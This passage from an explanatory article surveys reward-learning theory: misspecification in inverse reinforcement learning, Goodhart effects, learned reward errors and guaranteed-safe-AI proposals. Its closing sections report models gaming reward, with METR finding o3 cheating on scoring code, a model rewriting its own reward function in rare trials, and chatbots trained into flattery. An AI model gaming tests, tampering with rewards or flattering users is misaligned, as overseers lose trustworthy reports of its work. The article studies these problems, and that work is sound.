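Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from a starting state to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Potential shaping can add 900 to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.90, the later loss is worth 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 at the start, so the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.91, it is worth 910, and the indirect route loses 10 in value. Scaling up both changes can make this difference arbitrarily large.

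Skalse and Abate express this using the STARC distance. If any transition probability changes, every group of indistinguishable rewards contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum, or arbitrarily close to it. The same holds if the discount factor changes, as long as actions affect what happens next. So whatever the true reward is, some reward that fits the behaviour equally well is at a distance of about 0.5 or more from it. The result covers all three standard models, and any other model whose predictions do not change under redistribution (when transition probabilities change) or shaping (when the discount factor changes).

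### When the behavioural model is wrong

Suppose an IRL method assumes the behavioural model f, but people behave according to g. If the true reward is R, the method is given g(R) and finds a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). Roughly, f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is close enough to R. "Close enough" can mean that R′ and R order policies the same way, have the same optimal policies, or are within some STARC distance ε of each other. The definition also requires that f can explain any behaviour that g produces, and that the method would learn a reward close enough to R if f were correct.

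For the two exact standards, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple test. If assuming f yields a good enough reward when people follow f, it also does so when they follow g if and only if, for every reward R, g predicts the same behaviour that f predicts for some reward equivalent to R.

If we want the right policy ordering, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β. This is because, of the three changes to a reward that preserve the ordering, potential shaping and redistribution do not affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and scaling the reward has the same effect as scaling β. If a method assumes β = 2 for a person whose β is 1, it learns a reward half as large with the same policy ordering. But if the person is more careful in some states than in others, no single value of β describes them, and the method may learn the wrong ordering. The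 maximum causal entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong value of α.

Preserving only the optimal policies is easier. For this purpose, the Boltzmann-rational model still works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions are the most likely. This includes a person who usually takes the best action but otherwise picks at random, however bad the action. It does not include maximum causal entropy behaviour, in which a suboptimal action can be more likely than the best one.

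The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, even by this weaker standard. It assumes that every action a person takes is optimal, so a single kind of mistake changes which policies are optimal under the learned reward.

### Errors about the environment

A behavioural model also includes assumptions about the environment in which people act. None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor are even slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate nevertheless expected such small errors to have small effects on the policy ordering. When they later used STARC distances, they found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. No matter how small the error in the transition probabilities or discount factor, a STARC distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

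The reason is the same as for transfer. If a method assumes probabilities of ½ and ½ when the real ones are 0.51 and 0.49, it may learn a reward with an extra million for one outcome and minus a million for the other. These extra amounts cancel on average in the assumed environment but not in the real one. Judging the reward in the assumed environment does not help, because people whose rewards are very different in that environment may behave identically in the real one.

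Errors like these are hard to avoid. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to infer a person's discount factor from their behaviour. People may not even have a fixed one. Many psychological studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, which can make someone prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. Skalse and Abate studied such agents in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (AAAI 2025). They found that, in general, their behaviour does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy, even if the behavioural model is correct.

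Another approach is to learn the behavioural model from data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough for this. For example, a person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Choosing between them requires an assumption about people that does not come from their behaviour.

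### Small changes in observed behaviour

Even with the right model of the environment, an observer sees only a sample of a person's choices and has to estimate the policy from them. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, the learned reward can be at the maximum STARC distance from the true one, however small the error in the estimated policy.

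The proof uses rewards close to zero, such as the earlier pair (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which rank all policies in opposite orders. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the first action 50.25 per cent of the time under one reward and 49.75 per cent under the other. In a sample of 10,000 choices, the observed share is typically off by about half a percentage point, so an observer could easily infer the wrong reward.

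This example is less worrying than the theorem sounds, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses little if a system gets their preferences wrong. The STARC distance does not reflect this because it ignores the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate show that requiring the reward function to have some minimum length as a vector is not enough to exclude such cases, because adding a large amount of potential shaping can make a tiny reward longer.

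For the Boltzmann-rational model, it would be enough to set fixed upper and lower limits on the reward's length after removing shaping and redistribution. Continuity then guarantees some minimum difference in behaviour between rewards that are a given STARC distance apart. The rewards (1000, 900, 0) and (1000, 0, 900) show why the upper limit is needed. Under both, the agent takes the first action almost every time, so the observer learns almost nothing about the other two.

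### How far the results reach

The theorems assume unlimited data. The negative results therefore also hold for real methods, since having less data cannot narrow down the reward any further. The positive results are weaker in practice, because a method with limited data may not find the right group of rewards.

The guarantees are also worst-case, so the failures might involve only bizarre rewards. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate consider ruling out some rewards. Restricting only the true reward does not help with transfer or wrong environments, because every true reward belongs to a group with too much ambiguity. Restricting both the true reward and the rewards that the method may learn can help.

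Restricting rewards to depend only on the current state and action rules out redistribution, because the reward can no longer differ between outcomes of the same action, but it does not solve the problem for Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Adding γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) to the reward of each action still has the same effect as potential shaping in the assumed environment. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely next states, with Φ equal to 1,000 in the first and 0 in every other state. The action's reward rises by 450, and the reward of every action in the first next state falls by 1,000 (if the agent cannot return to that state directly). If the real probability of reaching that state is 0.51, the expected discounted loss is 459 instead of 450, so the changes no longer cancel, and a larger Φ makes the mismatch larger.

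Errors in the discount factor can become harmless if each reward function rewards only a single transition. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is only because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

The appendix also considers rewards weighted by probability. Suppose the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones, and the learning method always picks from this set if any reward in it fits the data. If the behavioural model is robust on this set, the learned reward is good enough with at least 95 per cent probability. This is a promising way to exclude rewards that assign a million to one place and minus a million to another. But Skalse and Abate leave more specific results to future work, so the theory does not yet show how often IRL would fail badly under realistic assumptions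 about what people want.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. But they prove that, under additional assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model.

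Skalse and Abate object that this result measures error by the ordinary distance between rewards, which is a poor guide to how they rank policies. They also object that it assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Their third objection is that many of the results rely on strong log-concavity, a condition that Hong and colleagues do not show to be typical. The assumption of a single best fit is more reasonable when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, since this leaves less room for shaping and redistribution. The bound may be useful in such cases, even though no similar guarantee holds for all rewards.

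Experiments also suggest that better behavioural models are worth having. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, simulated people with various biases described in psychology. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy led to large errors, sometimes worse than not learning from the behaviour at all. More accurate models reduced the errors. When the model was correct, an irrational person could reveal more about the reward than a rational one, just as Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals more than optimal behaviour in the theory.

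## How useful the formal results are for AI safety

An error in a learned reward does harm only once a system starts to optimise that reward. Two papers that Skalse coauthored study the effects of this optimisation, and they bring the theory closest to how developers train AI systems.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam marks reflect what students know until the pressure to do well leads some to cheat. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens when a system optimises a proxy.

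"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" models training as a point that moves through the polytope of occupancy measures, always in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. Inside the polytope, the point moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true value if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face of the polytope, it slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. That direction can be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, and then the true value falls. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

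The earlier example with one state, a true reward of (1, 0.9, 0), a proxy of (0.9, 1, 0) and γ = 0.9 shows both stages. An agent that chooses at random has a true value of 6.33. At first, training shifts probability from the useless third action to the two good ones. When the agent has stopped taking the third action, it takes the first 47 per cent of the time and the second 53 per cent, and the true value is 9.47. After that, training can raise the proxy only by replacing the first action with the second, which lowers the true value to 9.

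To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. For each true reward, they made ten proxies by blending it with an unrelated random reward, then gradually increased the strength of optimisation. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This rate depends on how the team generated the proxies, so we can't infer from it how often designed or learned rewards would fail this way.

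### When to stop

Suppose we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A training step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction, so the true value cannot fall while φ + θ is below 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy (after projection onto the space of the occupancy measures). In the example, θ is 10.4 degrees, so steps must stay within 79.6 degrees of the proxy's direction. The shift from the first action to the second is at 84.8 degrees, so the rule stops training at 9.47, just before the true value would fall.

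The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy could lose value. If the proxy in the example were exactly right, stopping would give a value of 9.53 instead of 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent across environments. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

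The harder problem is finding θ. If the assumed bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Experts could estimate θ by judging a sample of behaviour, but the theory suggests that inverse reinforcement learning is unlikely to bound it, because a slightly wrong model of the environment rules out any guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5, as the previous section explained. That distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, at which the rule would only allow steps within 30 degrees of the proxy's direction.

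### Low training error with high regret

Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on examples like the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues show that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every transition. If every transition makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, no single error exceeds ε/p. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions under which optimising the learned reward can lead to high regret.

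Suppose a chatbot can give an acceptable answer, with a true reward of 1, or a harmful one, with a true reward of 0. Harmful answers make up one in a million training examples. If the learned reward is correct for acceptable answers but 1.01 for harmful ones, its average error is about one in a million. A chatbot that maximises this reward gives the harmful answer every time. More data of the same kind may not help much, because if there are a million different harmful answers, they can't each make up more than a millionth of a dataset.

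Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures can still occur with the usual KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its learned reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy in the example gives the harmful answer one time in a million, a learned reward of 1.01 for that answer now changes almost nothing. But a learned reward of 14.8 makes the chatbot give it about half the time, and the average error is still only 15 in a million.

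The KL penalty is weak here because it grows with the logarithm of the change in probability. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 6, while the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues prefer is about 250,000. Even its square root, which their method uses, is about 500. A real reward model may never make an error as large as 14.8, but its average error on the training data is not enough to rule one out.

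### Skalse's case for theory

Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that safety claims about very powerful systems need quantitative guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can check. Skalse thinks experiments alone cannot provide enough assurance, and that research on the internal workings of neural networks might eventually do so but is progressing too slowly. Skalse therefore turns to learning theory, which can bound how much a system loses if its reward is somewhat wrong.

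Skalse argues that reward functions matter even though language models learn mostly by imitating text, because every other way of specifying a goal depends on what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. To invent new strategies and far surpass them, it needs something like a reward and a way to search for moves that increase it. Skalse expects the same in other fields once people want AI systems to go beyond human performance.

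The results do not assume any particular training algorithm. "Reinforcement learning" can mean a family of algorithms or the problem of making a sequence of decisions well, and Skalse's theorems are about the problem. Skalse compares them to game theory, which helps explain conflicts even when nobody involved is computing an equilibrium.

In February 2025, Skalse thought that a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic within perhaps one to three years. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right goal. The estimate assumed that the programme would get a bit more attention, but did not count on help from strong AI proof assistants. When a commenter asked whether the programme could come close to solving outer alignment, Skalse said that it could. The theory should either show how some form of reward learning can solve the problem, with a proof that it works, or explain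 why none can. A negative result would be useful to researchers, but it would not give developers a safe way to train a system.

Some of the results so far point towards that second outcome. Skalse hoped to make IRL work because ordinary behaviour provides far more data than people's ratings do. But in the same post he wrote that researchers should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward. The worst-case theorems show that small errors can do this, but not how often it happens with the kinds of rewards people have.

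Skalse had posted nothing more on the forum by April 2026, about fourteen months after the forecast. According to the King's College London page *Joar Skalse*, Skalse co-founded and ran the startup Deducto in 2025–26 and is now a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety.

### Simple environments and worst cases

Most of the theorems assume a single agent that always knows the exact state of a finite environment. A language model agent sees only text and files, and it deals with people and other programs. Skalse lists the extension to hidden states and several agents as an open problem, and warns that it is harder than it looks. Even a very general version of the single-agent problem has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player who never acts at random is easy to beat.

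Hidden states also matter because people care about things like suffering, which a system cannot observe directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this problem in its research priorities. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, which cites the 2022 paper on reward hacking, AISI asks when data can identify a true reward that depends on hidden states. If the data cannot identify it exactly, AISI suggests looking for upper and lower bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

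The negative results also mostly concern worst cases, which may be rare in actual training. One reply is that optimisation makes bad cases more likely than chance would. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises AISI's grant programme, considers provable guarantees appropriate where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Such pressure is a good reason not to rely on average errors, because a system that searches for a high proxy value will tend to find whatever the proxy overrates. But training will not necessarily find the worst policy the theorems allow, and estimating what it will find requires assumptions about the training process that most of this theory leaves out.

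### Goals that no reward function can express

All of these guarantees compare a proxy with a true reward, so they assume that a reward function can express what people want. Skalse and Abate proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this assumption is sometimes false. The theory uses Markovian rewards throughout, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on that step.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, and each action benefits a different person by 1. The goal is to make the worse-off person as well off as possible. With γ = 0.9, the best policy takes each action half the time, which gives each person 5. But value is linear in the occupancy measure, so an even mix can be optimal under a single reward function only if both actions have the same reward. Always taking the first action is then also optimal under that reward, although it leaves the second person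 with nothing.

Skalse and Abate prove similar results for many other ways of combining several objectives, for risk aversion, and for goals about what could happen, such as "always be able to return to the starting point". Other languages for stating goals also have gaps. Linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time, can express "press the button only finitely many times", which a reward function cannot, but it cannot rank three buttons from best to worst.

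The rest of the theory can still be useful despite these results, because a reward function might approximate such a goal well enough. Skalse has proposed studying when this is possible. Until this is known, a small STARC distance to the best available reward function guarantees little about a goal that no reward function captures.

### What a trained system pursues

A system could be trained on a perfect reward function and still learn to pursue something else. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a trained system adopts the goal its developers specified. Skalse concedes that his programme hardly helps with inner alignment, and that inner alignment may be a bigger problem than outer alignment.

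Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained system does not try to obtain reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a system can learn to solve tasks, or to look as if it has solved them, without pursuing the reward signal. Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Since 2022, Turner has come to think that systems that pursue reward for its own sake are more likely, because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner still does not expect such systems to arise spontaneously.

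Turner's argument weakens Skalse's theory less than it might seem to, because the STARC guarantee applies to any policy that does at least as well on the proxy as the policy it replaces, whatever the system's motives. If the proxy gives too much reward for flattery, training can make a chatbot flatter people even if the chatbot doesn't seek reward. The guarantee stops being useful when a system scores well in training but pursues a different goal after deployment, because its policy may then do badly on the proxy as well.

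### "Reward hacking" in language models

People now use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour in language models. The first is behaviour, such as flattery, that training reinforces because the reward function rates it too highly. The second is cheating on a task in the model's instructions, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The second often results from the first, but a model may also cheat because training with accurate rewards made it persistent, or because it learned from documents that describe cheating.

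METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported rates of the second kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of tasks. METR thinks the difference is partly because the model could see the full scoring code in the first set.

The 2022 definition fits the first kind of behaviour directly, with the training reward as the proxy. It can also describe the second if the test score is the proxy and the user's intention is the true reward. The pair is hackable if cheating raises the score and lowers the true reward. But this was true of both sets of tasks wherever cheating could raise the score, so the definition cannot explain why o3 cheated much more often on one of them. To explain that difference, researchers need to study how training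 shaped the model and what information it had about the scoring.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Skalse also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which David Dalrymple led. It proposes building AI systems with three components: a formal specification of what is safe, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The paper argues that this approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Skalse's work on rewards is most relevant to the specification.

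In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Dickson compares formal verification to the models structural engineers use to estimate tolerances in buildings and bridges, and is very sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

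One commenter replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws of everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The second point is stronger, because knowing these laws does not make it feasible to predict what a drug will do to a patient. Defenders also argue that a guarantee can tolerate some error in the world model, and that a system could switch to a safe mode when its model stops matching what it observes. Switching works best if the mismatch is visible before the harm occurs.

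The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning research because it expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the necessary capabilities soon. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* moves the £18 million set aside for that research to mathematical tools. It also says that timely international agreement on using such a system as a gatekeeper for AI has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity as a first use for its tools.

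AISI's support is broader, with its Alignment Project funding work in many fields, including economics and cognitive science as well as learning theory. The project made its first 60 grants in February 2026, after more than 800 applications, and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.
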